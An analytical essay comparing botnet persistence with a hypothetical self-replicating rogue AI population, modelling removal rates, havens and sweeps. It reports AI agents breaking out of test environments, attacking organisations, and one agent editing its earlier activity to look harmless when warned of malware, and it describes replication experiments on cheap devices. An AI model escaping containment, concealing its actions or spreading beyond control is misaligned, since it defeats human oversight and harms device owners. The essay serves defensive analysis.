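# Do botnets survive because defenders give them low priority, and would rogue AI be treated differently?

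## Botnets, their removal and the comparison with rogue AI

A botnet is a network of computers or other devices that someone has infected with malicious software and controls without their owners' consent. Botnets date from the early days of the internet and are still around, as The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes, despite two decades of operations against them. The Kimwolf botnet included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. In March 2026, the US Justice Department and German and Canadian police acted against four botnets that had infected a combined total of over 3 million cameras, video recorders and routers, according to DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026).

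This persistence now figures in a dispute about artificial intelligence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reported that security experts doubted this was feasible. If AI agents did begin to spread with nobody in charge of them, how well botnets predict what would happen next depends on why botnets last. They are a poor guide if they last because nobody tries very hard to remove them, since rogue AI would probably frighten governments into trying, but a rather good guide if they last because trying hard doesn't work.

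### How a botnet works

To build a botnet, an operator first runs software that scans the internet for devices with a known weakness and installs malicious code on the ones it can enter. The weakness can be as simple as an unchanged factory password. Mirai, the botnet that knocked Amazon, Twitter and many other sites offline in 2016, began with a list of 64 common factory usernames and passwords, as DoNews recounts. That was enough to capture large numbers of cameras and routers, because many people never change the login on these devices.

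An infected device then contacts a command server, the machine from which the operator sends instructions. In *Zero Botnets*, Healey and Knake (2018) found many of these servers at large commercial cloud companies, where operators had bought the service, typically with stolen credit card numbers. The devices usually find the server through a web domain, which operators buy from ordinary registrars.

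Botnet operators make money by using many devices together. One camera is nearly useless to a criminal, but a few hundred thousand can send a website so much traffic that real visitors cannot get in (a distributed denial-of-service attack), and the operator can then charge the victim to stop. Botnets also send spam, guess passwords and mine cryptocurrency. Many operators rent out the network instead of doing any of this themselves. Healey and Knake quote an estimate by the security expert Jim Lewis that a botnet costing $60 a day can do up to $720,000 of damage, and that renting one out brings a profit margin above 70 percent.

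An infected camera keeps filming. Its owner pays for the electricity and the connection but may notice nothing worse than a slight loss of speed, because the botnet's attacks harm strangers. The botnet's operator has good reason to keep the camera working, since the owner would unplug it if it stopped.

### Operators, command servers and infected devices

Defenders can target a botnet's operators, its command servers or the infected devices. A takedown cuts the operator off from the devices, for instance by seizing servers or domain names. A cleanup removes the malicious software from the devices themselves. Devices remain infected after a takedown, but people can easily mistake it for a cleanup because the attacks stop at once in both cases.

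Suppose an operator controls 10,000 home cameras through one rented server. If police arrest him but leave the server running, a partner who knows the password can take over the next morning. If police seize the server but don't catch the operator, the cameras stop receiving orders but keep their factory passwords, so he can rent another server and use his scanning software to retake most of them. If an internet provider cleans 9,000 of the cameras and does nothing else, the operator still has the other 1,000, a working server and a list of 9,000 devices with the same weak password as before.

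Healey and Knake describe the most effective operations against botnets as those that combine legal, police and technical measures. Courts order the seizure of servers and domains, and police arrest anyone they can reach. Internet providers divert the infected devices' traffic away from the operator, software companies issue patches, and technical experts delete the malware or take control of it.

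"Priority" here means the money, staff, legal authority and tolerance of collateral damage that defenders commit to removing a threat. Raising it would plausibly help some kinds of work more than others. More investigators and quicker warrants should lead to more server seizures, at least where courts cooperate. Arrests depend on a government being willing to make them, and more US spending alone would not change that. Cleanup requires getting into millions of privately owned devices, or persuading millions of people who have noticed nothing wrong to act.

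### What a rogue AI population would be

A rogue AI population would consist of copies of an AI agent that run, obtain computing power and make further copies outside any person's control. Researchers call this ability autonomous replication and adaptation. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), describes it as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control. The agent may copy the model's weights, which are very large files of numbers, or it may copy something much smaller. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that some agents owe their identity to text files of around 50 kilobytes, which are far easier to move.

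As of the end of November 2026, no such population is known to have sustained itself in the wild. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a sealed environment and into the AI company Hugging Face, and other models attacked real organisations during tests that had mistakenly given them internet access. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) classes breaking in and breaking out as having happened, and full escape as hypothetical. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 30 November 2026) sorts the year's stories into an exploited containment system, misconfigured evaluations, a misplaced trust between a coding tool and its host, and a controlled study with a decoy. None of these involved a self-sustaining population. Sceptics add that the agents were working towards goals set by people. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told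 Gulf News that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

The closest case to rogue AI so far was run by criminals. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy AI service and captured an attacking agent's full instructions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The agent was to find exposed AI services, use them for its own reasoning at their owners' expense, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 actions before it needed human approval. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec as seeing "a design meant to sustain itself". But the decoy never executed the attackers' tools, and Symantec did not say how many victims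 there were. The system is better thought of as a botnet with an AI model inside it, because it has operators whom police could in principle arrest.

People disagree about how soon an AI could spread itself across real devices, and most of the dispute concerns two experiments by Zhou and Freeman. In the first, they split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that no box had enough memory for the whole model, but together they ran it slowly. In the second, they put an AI worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) on one of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Its task was to reach the others and start a working model on each. Among open-weight models, whose parameters are published so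 that anyone can run them, only GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate, and they expect the number of copies of a replicator built on them to double every few days.

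The objections to this are good. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login, as Nolan reports. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that he detected "vendor exaggeration". Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a standard study of Mirai, thinks "self-replicating" is the wrong word for a model split across several devices. He expects something more like a small program on each device that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Yet Bailey also told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) that he thinks self-replicating models are real and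 that "we'll see them". The experiments are decent evidence that many of the parts for such models exist, but only weak evidence of when the models will appear.

A replicator of this kind would, by definition, have no operator to arrest. If it carried its own weights, it would also need no command server, and Zhou and Freeman stress that there would be no central point to shut off. Defenders could then remove it only by cleaning up the infected devices. Other designs would be easier to stop. An agent made of text files depends on a model stored elsewhere, and if a company hosts that model, the company can cut the agent off. The largest models need data centres, where, as Nolan notes, their developers can more easily watch them and shut them down. Even the model on the TV boxes could stop working if one box were lost, unless another box held the same piece. The comparison with botnets is therefore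 closest for small open-weight models on cheap hardware.

### The inference and its rival

The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. Botnets persist in spite of repeated takedowns.
2. They persist because defenders tolerate them. The harm is bearable, so nobody commits the priority that removal would take.
3. Governments would not tolerate a rogue AI population once they had recognised it.
4. So a recognised rogue AI population would meet a much larger effort, and that effort would remove it.

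The rival argument starts from the same fact.

1. Botnets persist in spite of repeated takedowns.
2. They persist because of structural limits, meaning obstacles that remain when priority rises: countries and hosting companies that shelter operators, the sheer number of devices, and machines that nobody cleans.
3. AI agents would run on the same kinds of machine in the same countries, so the same limits would protect them.
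4. So a rogue AI population could outlast even a determined effort.

Both arguments are reconstructed from claims that different people have defended. Both sides accept the first step. Healey and Knake come close to the second step of the hopeful argument when they attack the conventional wisdom that botnets should be managed rather than eliminated. The comparison is reassuring only if that argument's third and fourth steps hold, and the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Hjalmar Wijk have debated whether an effort to eliminate rogue AI would work. The rival argument's conclusion resembles Anthropic's advice, which Cybernews quotes, to harden systems but also prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

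The hopeful argument has a gap between its second step and its fourth. Low priority may fully explain why botnets are still here, but we don't know whether a serious effort to remove them would work, because nobody has made one. It might still fail. Perhaps defenders even give botnets low priority because they have learned that removal is expensive and doesn't last.

The rival argument is weakest at its third step. An AI model needs far more memory and processing than Mirai did, and a TV box running part of one may slow down enough for its owner to notice. John Thickstun of Cornell University told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that agents would somehow have to obtain advanced chips, which are scarce. He was talking about a takeover of the internet, though, and a population of agents could persist for years without one. AI agents might also avoid limits that botnets face.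 Bailey told Engadget that someone had to recompile Mirai by hand for each new type of processor, whereas in Zhou and Freeman's tests a model with 9 billion parameters got itself working on 8 of 9 types of hardware.

An intermediate view is that higher priority can keep a population small but cannot bring it to zero and hold it there. Healey and Knake, who want zero as the official goal, concede that reaching it is likely impossible. For a botnet, a small remnant may be tolerable, since a network of 500 cameras can do little damage. But if a population copies itself, any survivors can start the growth again, so the effort has to continue for as long as they exist.

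### Evidence that would tell them apart

Some botnets did get high priority because governments came to see them as threats to national security. These cases are the closest thing to a test of whether botnets survive because defenders tolerate them. If tolerance is the explanation, those botnets should have disappeared for good. If structural limits are the explanation, the botnets should have shrunk and then returned, or their operators should have built replacements from the same unprotected devices.

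A second test is whether cleanup improves where incentives have changed. During the Mirai outbreak, some internet providers notified customers with infected devices and restricted their access, "to great effect" according to Engadget. Britain has since banned easily guessed default passwords on connected devices. If modest measures like these cut infections sharply and keep them down, then the large number of machines left infected is largely a policy choice. It looks much more like a structural limit if infections barely change, or fall only where owners were already careful.

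Under the hopeful argument, governments would make a large effort against a rogue AI population only once they had recognised it, so much depends on how long recognition takes. The incidents of 2026 suggest it could be slow. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in every case it examined, and sometimes weeks or months, even though these were tests run by organisations that knew an AI agent was at work. In one test, when someone warned that the agent's code contained malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A population that doubled every three days would grow more than a hundredfold in three weeks, possibly before any government had begun to treat it as a priority.

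## How much removal effort elimination requires

Whether extra effort eliminates a population or only shrinks it depends on how fast new members appear and how fast defenders remove them. White, Kephart and Chess of IBM applied a model from the study of disease to malware in *Computer Viruses* (1995). In their model, an infected computer has some chance each day of infecting another (the virus's birth rate) and some chance that its owner will find the virus and clean it up (the death rate). If the birth rate is higher, the virus can spread until the number of infected computers levels off. If the death rate is higher, the virus always dies out, though it may cause small outbreaks first.

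A simplified version of this model can express the dispute about botnets and rogue AI in numbers. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows these rates for a rogue AI population. N is the number of infected machines or running copies. Each day, L new ones arrive from outside, each existing one makes b more, and defenders remove a share m of the population. The daily change in the population is then L + bN − mN.

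### Steady inflow and self-copying

If a botnet's devices don't infect each other (b = 0) and its operator adds 1,000 new ones a day from his own server (L = 1,000), the botnet stops growing when daily removals equal daily additions, which happens at L/m devices. If defenders remove 1 percent of the devices per day (m = 0.01), the botnet settles at 100,000 devices. If they remove 10 percent (m = 0.1), it settles at 10,000. No value of m brings the number to zero while the operator keeps adding devices. To eliminate this botnet, defenders have to stop the additions by arresting the operator or fixing the weakness he uses.

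Something similar seems to happen in practice. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) tracked Hajime and Mozi, two botnets descended from Mirai, and found that new infections offset disinfections, so the total number of infected devices stayed fairly stable even as the numbers in individual networks changed drastically. It concluded that most newly infected devices had probably either just been installed or been infected before. If so, much of the cleanup was wasted, because people cleaned devices without fixing the weakness that had let the malware in.

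By contrast, a population that copies itself and has no inflow changes by (b − m)N per day, so it shrinks only if the removal rate m is greater than the copying rate b. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average (b = 0.1). At m = 0.09 the population doubles about every 69 days, and at m = 0.11 it halves about every 69 days. A small increase in effort can therefore decide whether the population survives. Beyond that, more effort mainly speeds up elimination. Removing 100,000 copies would take just over three years at m = 0.11, but under four months at m = 0.2.

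In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) apply the same equation to AI agents that break into computers to run more agents. In the simplest version of their theory, growth depends on how often an agent's attempts succeed, how many agents each success adds and what share of agents is lost in the meantime. The size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows, because a population ten times as large has ten times the additions and ten times the losses.

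### The ceiling on removal

Doubling the budget probably won't double m, because defenders make the easiest removals first. A simple formula with this shape is

m = M × E/(E + k)

where E is effort, M is the ceiling that m approaches as effort becomes unlimited, and k is the effort that gets defenders halfway to the ceiling. The formula is an assumption, and other curves that flatten out would make the same point.

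If M is greater than b, defenders can eliminate the population with any effort above k × b/(M − b). When b is 0.1, that threshold is k if M is 0.2 and ten times k if M is 0.11. If M is 0.09, no amount of effort is enough. The disagreement is therefore about whether M is greater than b, because priority decides the outcome only if it is.

The persistence of botnets is poor evidence about M, the ceiling on m. If defenders increase their effort only until the damage is bearable, the botnet population will hold steady with m roughly equal to b, whether M is barely above b or fifty times as high.

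Attempts to eradicate animal pests show how hard it is to reach zero. In *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, Bomford and O'Brien (2020) found that nobody had eradicated a well-established introduced pest from any continent, despite numerous attempts. They argue that eradication is possible only if removal outpaces population growth at every density, no animals come in from outside, and every animal that can breed is at risk of removal. The first condition is hard to meet because the last animals are the hardest to find. On Raoul Island in New Zealand, which covers less than 3,000 hectares, hunters spent 1,000 days finding the last feral goat, and the last five goats cost $10,000 each.

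In the model, m falls as the population gets smaller. I would not apply this to computers without adjustment, because a defender can scan the whole internet for devices that answer in a recognisable way, so a rare device is about as easy to find as a common one. But scans don't reach machines behind a home router or inside a company's network, and an AI agent might avoid answering. Bomford and O'Brien point out that somebody must keep paying for the work when catches and damage are both very low. Defenders may therefore give the work lower priority just before it is finished.

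The way machines connect to each other can also limit how much of a botnet can be removed. *Ethics in rotten apples* (2023) simulated a "white worm", a benevolent program that spreads from device to device and removes a botnet. When any device could contact any other, the botnet ended at essentially zero under a wide range of conditions. When a few devices had very many connections and most had few, the botnet kept more than 20 percent of the devices even if the white worm was extremely forceful. *Networking* (2011) describes a related result by the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani, who found that in some networks with such highly connected devices, a virus can persist however low its spreading rate. They suggested this as a reason why computer viruses persist at low levels despite anti-virus software.

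### Havens

Suppose 1,000 copies are in a haven, meaning a country or hosting company that will not act against the machines it shelters, and 20 copies a day spread from there to the rest of the world. Outside the haven, b is 0.05 and m is 0.25, so removal is well above the threshold and the population would die out without the inflow. *Population Processes with Immigration* (Han, Molchanov and Whitmeyer, 2018) shows that such a population settles on average at the inflow divided by m − b, which here is 20/0.20, or 100 copies. By the paper's formula for the variance, the number would typically fluctuate by about 11 in either direction, so it would practically never fall to zero by chance.

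If defenders double m to 0.5, about 44 copies remain outside. If they remove copies after one day on average (m = 1), about 21 remain. The haven still holds 1,000 copies in either case, so the first doubling of effort reduces the world total from 1,100 to 1,044. Removing the haven's copies and stopping the outflow would bring the total to zero. At the original m of 0.25, the 100 copies outside would then fall to an average of less than one in about 23 days.

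Bomford and O'Brien's second condition for eradication is that immigration must be prevented. A campaign in Scotland eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, while campaigns on the European mainland, where muskrats were widespread, failed. California "successfully" eradicated the oriental fruit fly 15 times, but it kept reappearing.

Machines that nobody will ever clean have the same effect as a foreign data centre if copies can spread from them, so a haven doesn't have to be a country. A defender with a high average removal rate could still fail because a small group of machines has a removal rate of zero.

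### Delay, sweeps and luck

A population that doubles every 5 days grows 64-fold if defenders wait 30 days to start removing copies. In the basic model, this delay means defenders need more time, but it doesn't change whether they eliminate the population, because they remove a fixed share of the copies however many there are. If the removal rate exceeds the copying rate by 0.1 per day, a 64-fold larger population takes about 42 extra days to eliminate.

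But removing a fixed share of a population 64 times as large takes 64 times as much work each day, and real defenders have limited staff. Suppose they can remove at most 5,000 copies a day, and the population starts at 1,000 and doubles every 5 days. At first it adds about 140 copies a day, which they could easily handle. After 26 days it adds more than 5,000 a day, and the same team can no longer shrink it. Defenders who could have eliminated the population early can therefore lose that ability by waiting. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) makes a similar distinction for diseases. An outbreak can establish itself without ever exceeding the capacity for treatment, so the two risks need separate estimates.

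Defenders might instead make one big sweep. If it removes 99 percent of the copies and the remainder doubles every 10 days, the population is back at its old size in about 66 days. If it removes 99.9 percent, recovery takes about 100 days. Repeated sweeps could still work. With a sweep every 60 days, each peak would be 64 percent of the one before, provided that every sweep removed 99 percent. Later sweeps would fall short of that if the survivors were on machines that the sweeps could not reach.

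In March 1992, computer users carried out something like a worldwide sweep for viruses when news stories predicted that one called Michelangelo would wipe out the data on huge numbers of computers on 6 March. People queued around the block for anti-virus software. As White and colleagues recount, these people found far more viruses of other kinds than copies of Michelangelo, and reports of infections dropped for the next few months. But removing viruses remained a high priority for only about two weeks, and the sweep reduced their numbers only temporarily.

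A small population can also die out by chance, even when b exceeds m. The formula that Thompson and colleagues use for epidemics implies that n copies die out with probability (m/b)^n, if their lines of descent are independent and there are plenty of machines left to infect. With b = 0.1 and m = 0.08, a single copy's line dies out with probability 0.8. A sweep that removes 99 percent of 1,000 copies leaves 10, which have about an 11 percent chance of dying out. The same sweep against 5,000 copies leaves 50, and the chance falls to about 1 in 70,000.

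Elimination would be more likely if the agents needed each other. In the second part of their theory, Crawley and Tanaka let agents pool their work when they attack, so larger groups succeed more often. The population then declines if it falls below a critical size. In one of their examples, a group of 16 agents shrinks while a group larger than about 463 grows, although the individual agents are no more capable. Suppression could then lead to elimination, because defenders would only have to push the population below the critical size and keep m steady. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and make no claim about where the threshold would be for real agents. The threshold also wouldn't help defenders against an agent that can spread well enough alone.

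### What the model leaves out

The basic model treats b and m as fixed, but the target can adapt. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) notes that operators who remain free after an incomplete takedown may rebuild the botnet to be more resilient, making the next takedown harder. Goats also adapted during the 12-year Raoul Island campaign. Survivors learned to avoid hunters and dogs. They also had more food as their numbers fell and doubled their birth rate, so hunters had to remove twice the share of animals to keep the population falling. If removal effort increases slowly, the threshold for elimination could rise before the effort reaches it, which is a reason to start with a large effort.

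The model also assumes an unlimited supply of machines. *Analysis of Contagion Dynamics with Active Cyber Defenders* (2023) gives the standard equation for a limited supply, in which the infected share settles at 1 − m/b. If b is five times m, 80 percent of the machines end up infected. This limit stops growth but doesn't help with elimination, because each machine that defenders clean can be infected again. Making machines permanently immune does help. If b is 0.1 and m is 0.05, the population would shrink once defenders had secured more than half of the vulnerable machines, even without removing copies any faster.

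Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to defenders. White and colleagues found that viruses that infect program files almost disappeared in the early 1990s, and credited Microsoft Windows rather than anti-virus software. Windows often failed to start on a computer with such a virus, so the owner had to remove it to get back to work. The Jerusalem virus, among the most common in 1990, caused only five incidents in their sample in 1994, while viruses that Windows users could overlook kept spreading.

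Finally, the model treats each removal as a separate event, but copies of one AI model share many features. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared prompts and common model versions can cluster failures, which may help defenders greatly. If 1,000 copies fail independently, with m/b at 0.8 as before, the chance that they are all eliminated by luck is effectively zero. If they all share a flaw, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of finding it and using it everywhere at once, the chance of elimination is at least 5 percent. This shared weakness is most extreme when all the agents depend on one company's hosted model.

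## The case that botnets survive because they are tolerated

Most of the people who could remove a botnet lose nothing by leaving it alone. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this argument about the owners of infected computers in a 2006 CITP Blog post, *Why So Little Attention to Botnets?* He guessed that between 1 and 5 percent of the computers on the internet were infected, and asked why so few people outside the field talked about it. He pointed out that botnets exploit an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who could prevent it. A well-designed bot (the malicious program on an infected computer) harms only strangers, so the computer's owner has little reason to remove it.

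Some bots install real antivirus software to keep rival malware out. Felten argued that a purely selfish owner might therefore even prefer to have a bot, if it attacked only other people and kept out malware that would spy on him. One reader objected that no owner wants an infected computer. That is probably true, but the argument depends only on owners not going to any trouble over an infection.

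### Why companies and police leave botnets alone

Internet providers can often see suspicious traffic and contact the customer it comes from. But this costs them money and may annoy the customer, and most of the benefit goes to other providers' customers. Healey and Knake found that many providers don't see fighting botnets as part of their business, and that selling filtering or extra bandwidth to victims is profitable. Providers used to argue that net neutrality rules required them to carry any traffic that didn't harm their own systems. By 2018 the US government had ended those rules, and a 2015 law had given providers broad protection from liability for blocking malicious traffic, but they still had no financial reason to block it.

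Some companies that protect websites from attack have a reason to want the attacks to continue. During the Mirai outbreak, an executive at one of them, ProxyPipe, told the botnet's operator, "We just wanted the attacks to get smaller". Healey and Knake think flat-rate protection gives better incentives, because a company that charges a fixed fee saves money when there are fewer attacks.

Hosting companies and domain registrars earn money from botnet operators. In 2017, the French company OVH hosted the most botnet command servers, followed by Amazon, even though the Mirai botnet had attacked OVH. The registrar NameCheap sold botnet operators 11,878 domains that year, about a quarter of the total. According to Healey and Knake, such companies could quickly find and close these accounts but have no financial interest in doing so unless someone pressures them.

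Device makers are in a similar position. A manufacturer that gives every camera its own password and keeps issuing security updates has higher costs than a competitor that does neither. Most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be attacked through hijacked cameras.

Police who pursue a botnet also do work that mostly benefits people elsewhere. Suppose a botnet of devices in 40 countries knocks a shop in Leeds offline. Local police could spend months tracing the operator, only to find that he lives abroad and that nearly all his future victims would have been abroad too. Anderson, Barton and colleagues argue in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) that police have less motive and less opportunity to act when crime crosses borders in this way. They add that inflated counts of attackers and malicious websites have led some forces to think the problem is too large and diffuse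 to tackle, when a few gangs are behind many of the incidents.

### What defenders spend money on

The same study estimated what the world spent each year on dealing with cybercrime.

| Type of spending | Estimated annual cost worldwide |
|---|---|
| Users cleaning up infected machines | $10 billion |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion |
| Developing software patches | $1 billion |
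| Law enforcement | $400 million |
| Cleanup by internet providers | $40 million |

Anderson and colleagues trust some of these figures only to the nearest order of magnitude, and the law enforcement figure covers all cybercrime, not just botnets. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from Felten's argument. People and companies spent more than $20 billion on looking after their own machines. Less than half a billion went to catching criminals and cleaning up other people's machines, work that mostly benefits strangers.

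Botnet operators earned very little. The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 made its owners about $2.7 million, while preventing spam probably cost over $1 billion. Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate that a botnet operator earned at most 50 cents per machine per year, or about $190 a week from 20,000 machines. They concluded that the world should perhaps spend less on protection such as antivirus software and "an awful lot more" on catching and punishing criminals. For ordinary crime, societies already spend more on criminal justice than on private protection. In Canada in 2003, the criminal justice system cost $13 billion and private protection $10 billion.

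Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019) came to broadly the same conclusion seven years later in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*. They added that we are "particularly bad" at prosecuting the people who run infrastructure for other criminals, a group that includes botnet operators. Clayton (2019), a co-author of that paper, listed law enforcement budgets and botnets in *Plus Ça Change* among the things that had not changed since 2012. He also said criminals still didn't expect to be caught and were mostly right. This fits the view that botnets survive because defenders give them low priority. But if budgets and botnets both stayed the same, we can't tell whether larger budgets would have reduced botnets.

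### The argument for a target of zero

Healey and Knake describe tolerance of botnets as a deliberate policy as well as a result of bad incentives. They reject the conventional view that botnets are part of having an open, global internet and that trying to get rid of them would harm innovation and freedom. They give three reasons. Foreign governments use botnets to silence people in other countries, as China did when it attacked the *New York Times*. A hostile government could take control of millions of devices and shut down a country's networks, or even the whole internet. The economic damage may be manageable now, but it will grow with the number of poorly secured devices.

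Healey and Knake want governments to adopt zero botnets as a goal, modeled on aviation safety. When a passenger died on a US airliner in April 2018, the first such death in over nine years, investigators thoroughly reviewed engine safety. Healey and Knake hope that a target of zero would lead people to treat each remaining botnet the same way, as a failure that needs an explanation.

The United States is their main example of why a low infection rate isn't enough. Fewer than 0.1 percent of its devices were infected, and it had the eighth-cleanest networks of the 20 rich countries they compared. Yet it was among the top five sources of denial-of-service attacks in every quarter of 2017. In a country with a billion connected devices, 0.1 percent would be a million devices, far more than an attacker needs.

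This example could support either explanation. The United States achieved its low rate without a coordinated national programme, so a serious effort might well reduce it further. But defenders would have to get extremely close to zero before the attacks became weak, and the last infected devices may be much harder to clean than the first.

In April 2013 the FBI began Operation Clean Slate, which aimed to reduce or eliminate botnets that threatened the US economy and Americans' privacy. The FBI shut down several botnets, but Healey and Knake found no measurable fall in the number of botnets, the harm they caused or the number of infected devices.

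This is weaker evidence against the low-priority explanation than it first seems, because Clean Slate, whatever it involved, did not produce a surge in takedowns. Healey and Knake also counted major takedowns by all organisations, and found four in 2012, three in 2013 and one in 2014. The episode is decent evidence that taking down a few botnets a year doesn't reduce the total, but we can learn little from it about what a much larger effort would do.

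Healey and Knake counted 23 partial or complete botnet takedowns in ten years. They say that takedowns are nobody's full-time job and rely on a small pool of experts borrowed from other work. To fix this, they propose an independent organisation with a budget of $10 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Anderson and colleagues' estimate for antivirus software. In *To Get to Zero Botnets, Don’t Wait for Governments to Lead*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake adds that private companies could do most of the work, although only governments can arrest operators.

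If $10 million really is enough to run such an organisation, it is hard to explain why none exists except by low priority. But the organisation is expected to carry out "multiple takedowns per year", and the world already averaged more than two a year. The new organisation might double or triple the number of takedowns and still leave most botnets running.

### Twelve causes and two explanations

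Healey and Knake list twelve reasons why botnets persist, grouped under technology, organisation and economics. The table instead lists a reason under low priority if giving botnets higher priority could remove it, and under structural limits if not.

| Cause | Explanation it supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers fake the addresses their traffic comes from | Low priority | Engineers developed a fix in the late 1990s, but many networks still don't use it |
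| Some hosting companies shelter criminals | Structural limit | Many are in countries with weak police or poor relations with the West |
| Cheap, insecure devices are multiplying | Both | Governments can set standards for new devices, but old ones stay in use |
| Cryptocurrencies hide who receives ransoms | Structural limit | Police can watch for criminals changing them into ordinary money, but can't abolish them |
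| Takedowns are complicated | Low priority | They are nobody's full-time job |
| Companies ignore reports of abuse | Low priority | They face few consequences |
| Countries cooperate poorly | Both | A government can strengthen its own response team but can't make others help |
| Defenders can't identify the owners of infected devices | Low priority | Privacy laws restrict what providers can share, and legislatures could change them |
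| Attacks are cheap and profitable | Both | Profits depend on how often defenders interrupt operators and how cheaply operators rebuild |
| Some protection companies benefit from attacks | Low priority | Different contracts would change their incentives |
| Botnets mostly harm third parties | Low priority | Fees or legal liability could make others share the cost |
| Internet providers gain little by acting | Low priority | Fees or rules could give them a reason to act |

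Seven of the twelve causes support the low-priority explanation, two support structural limits and three support both. People have already designed remedies for several of the seven. For example, Healey and Knake suggest that a provider with more than a permitted share of infected devices should pay a fee or buy credits from a cleaner network, much as factories do for pollution. Known but unused remedies are better evidence of low priority than small budgets are, because they show that defenders could remove more infected devices than they do.

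But this count treats legal authority as part of priority. If priority meant only money and staff, privacy law would be a structural limit. Even the obstacle posed by sheltered hosting companies depends partly on how much collateral damage governments will accept. Healey and Knake oppose cutting off all traffic from these companies because the companies also have legitimate customers, but a more frightened government might do it anyway.

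The causes also differ in importance. Defenders could fix all seven low-priority causes and still fail to eliminate botnets if sheltered operators kept infecting new devices, as in the earlier example of a haven.

ProxyPipe's experience during the Mirai outbreak shows how hard it can be to tell whether a botnet survives because it is tolerated or because of structural limits. ProxyPipe's vice president, Robert Coelho, traced the botnet's command server to a hosting company in Ukraine, which ignored his complaints. So did the company that protected the host from attacks. He then asked four upstream internet providers, which didn't help, before a fifth, TeliaSonera, cut off the server's connection through its network. The attacks shrank to a size that ProxyPipe could manage. Coelho couldn't make the host cooperate, which looks like a structural limit, but he didn't need its cooperation, and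 the other four providers could have tried to help sooner.

### A proposal to detect botnets earlier

Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, including Knake, developed the technical side of this argument in *Zero Botnets: An Observe-Pursue-Counter Approach* (2021). They complain of "a lack of prioritization" among governments for botnets that aren't involved in significant fraud or wiretapping. They argue that governments shouldn't leave the defence of the internet to technology companies, just as they don't leave the defence of the sea to fishing companies.

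The proposed system would use sensors at major junctions of the internet to record which addresses send data to which others, but not the content. Software would replace the addresses with codes, learn what normal traffic looks like, and flag anything unusual. In one set of real traffic, it found regular bursts from about 75 sources to about 10 destinations, the pattern infected devices produce when they report to command servers. Investigators would need to uncover the real addresses only for suspicious traffic like this. The aim is to find a botnet while its operator is still setting it up, instead of months later when it has spread.

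Kepner and colleagues estimate that storing a year of this data would cost at least $3 million for North America and $15 million for the world. The estimate excludes sensors and staff, but it makes the volume of traffic look like a much weaker excuse than it once was. Parts of the proposed system already existed, since research projects such as CAIDA and MAWI had long collected internet traffic and shared anonymised versions with other researchers. The proposal would greatly expand this work.

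The proposal covers observing botnets in much more detail than removing them, and it doesn't settle who would run the system or how to protect privacy. Earlier detection would help where defenders now arrive too late, since a small botnet has fewer devices to clean. It would help less with a hosting company that ignores complaints, because the company can ignore earlier and more accurate ones too.

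### Whether a larger effort would work

Anderson and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt that more takedowns would help. An operator who loses a botnet can cheaply buy a new one from criminals who infect computers to order. Around 2012, these criminals charged $130 to install malware on 1,000 computers in the United States, and as little as $3 for 1,000 in China.

But even if replacing machines is cheap, frequent takedowns could work where occasional ones fail completely. Anderson and colleagues assume an average price of $50 per 1,000 machines, so replacing a botnet of 20,000 machines costs $1,000, or just over five weeks' income at $190 a week. An operator who loses his botnet once a year can afford this, but one who loses it every month makes a loss. This calculation uses old prices and ignores operators who infect machines themselves at almost no cost.

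The Carnegie Endowment (2024) similarly argues that although some groups rebuild quickly and cheaply, more frequent takedowns that take longer to recover from may help significantly. It adds that there is no standard way to measure how effective takedowns are. *Marked for Disruption* describes their success as mixed and says that researchers understand very little about how operators respond. Without better measurements, neither side can say how much doubling the effort would achieve.

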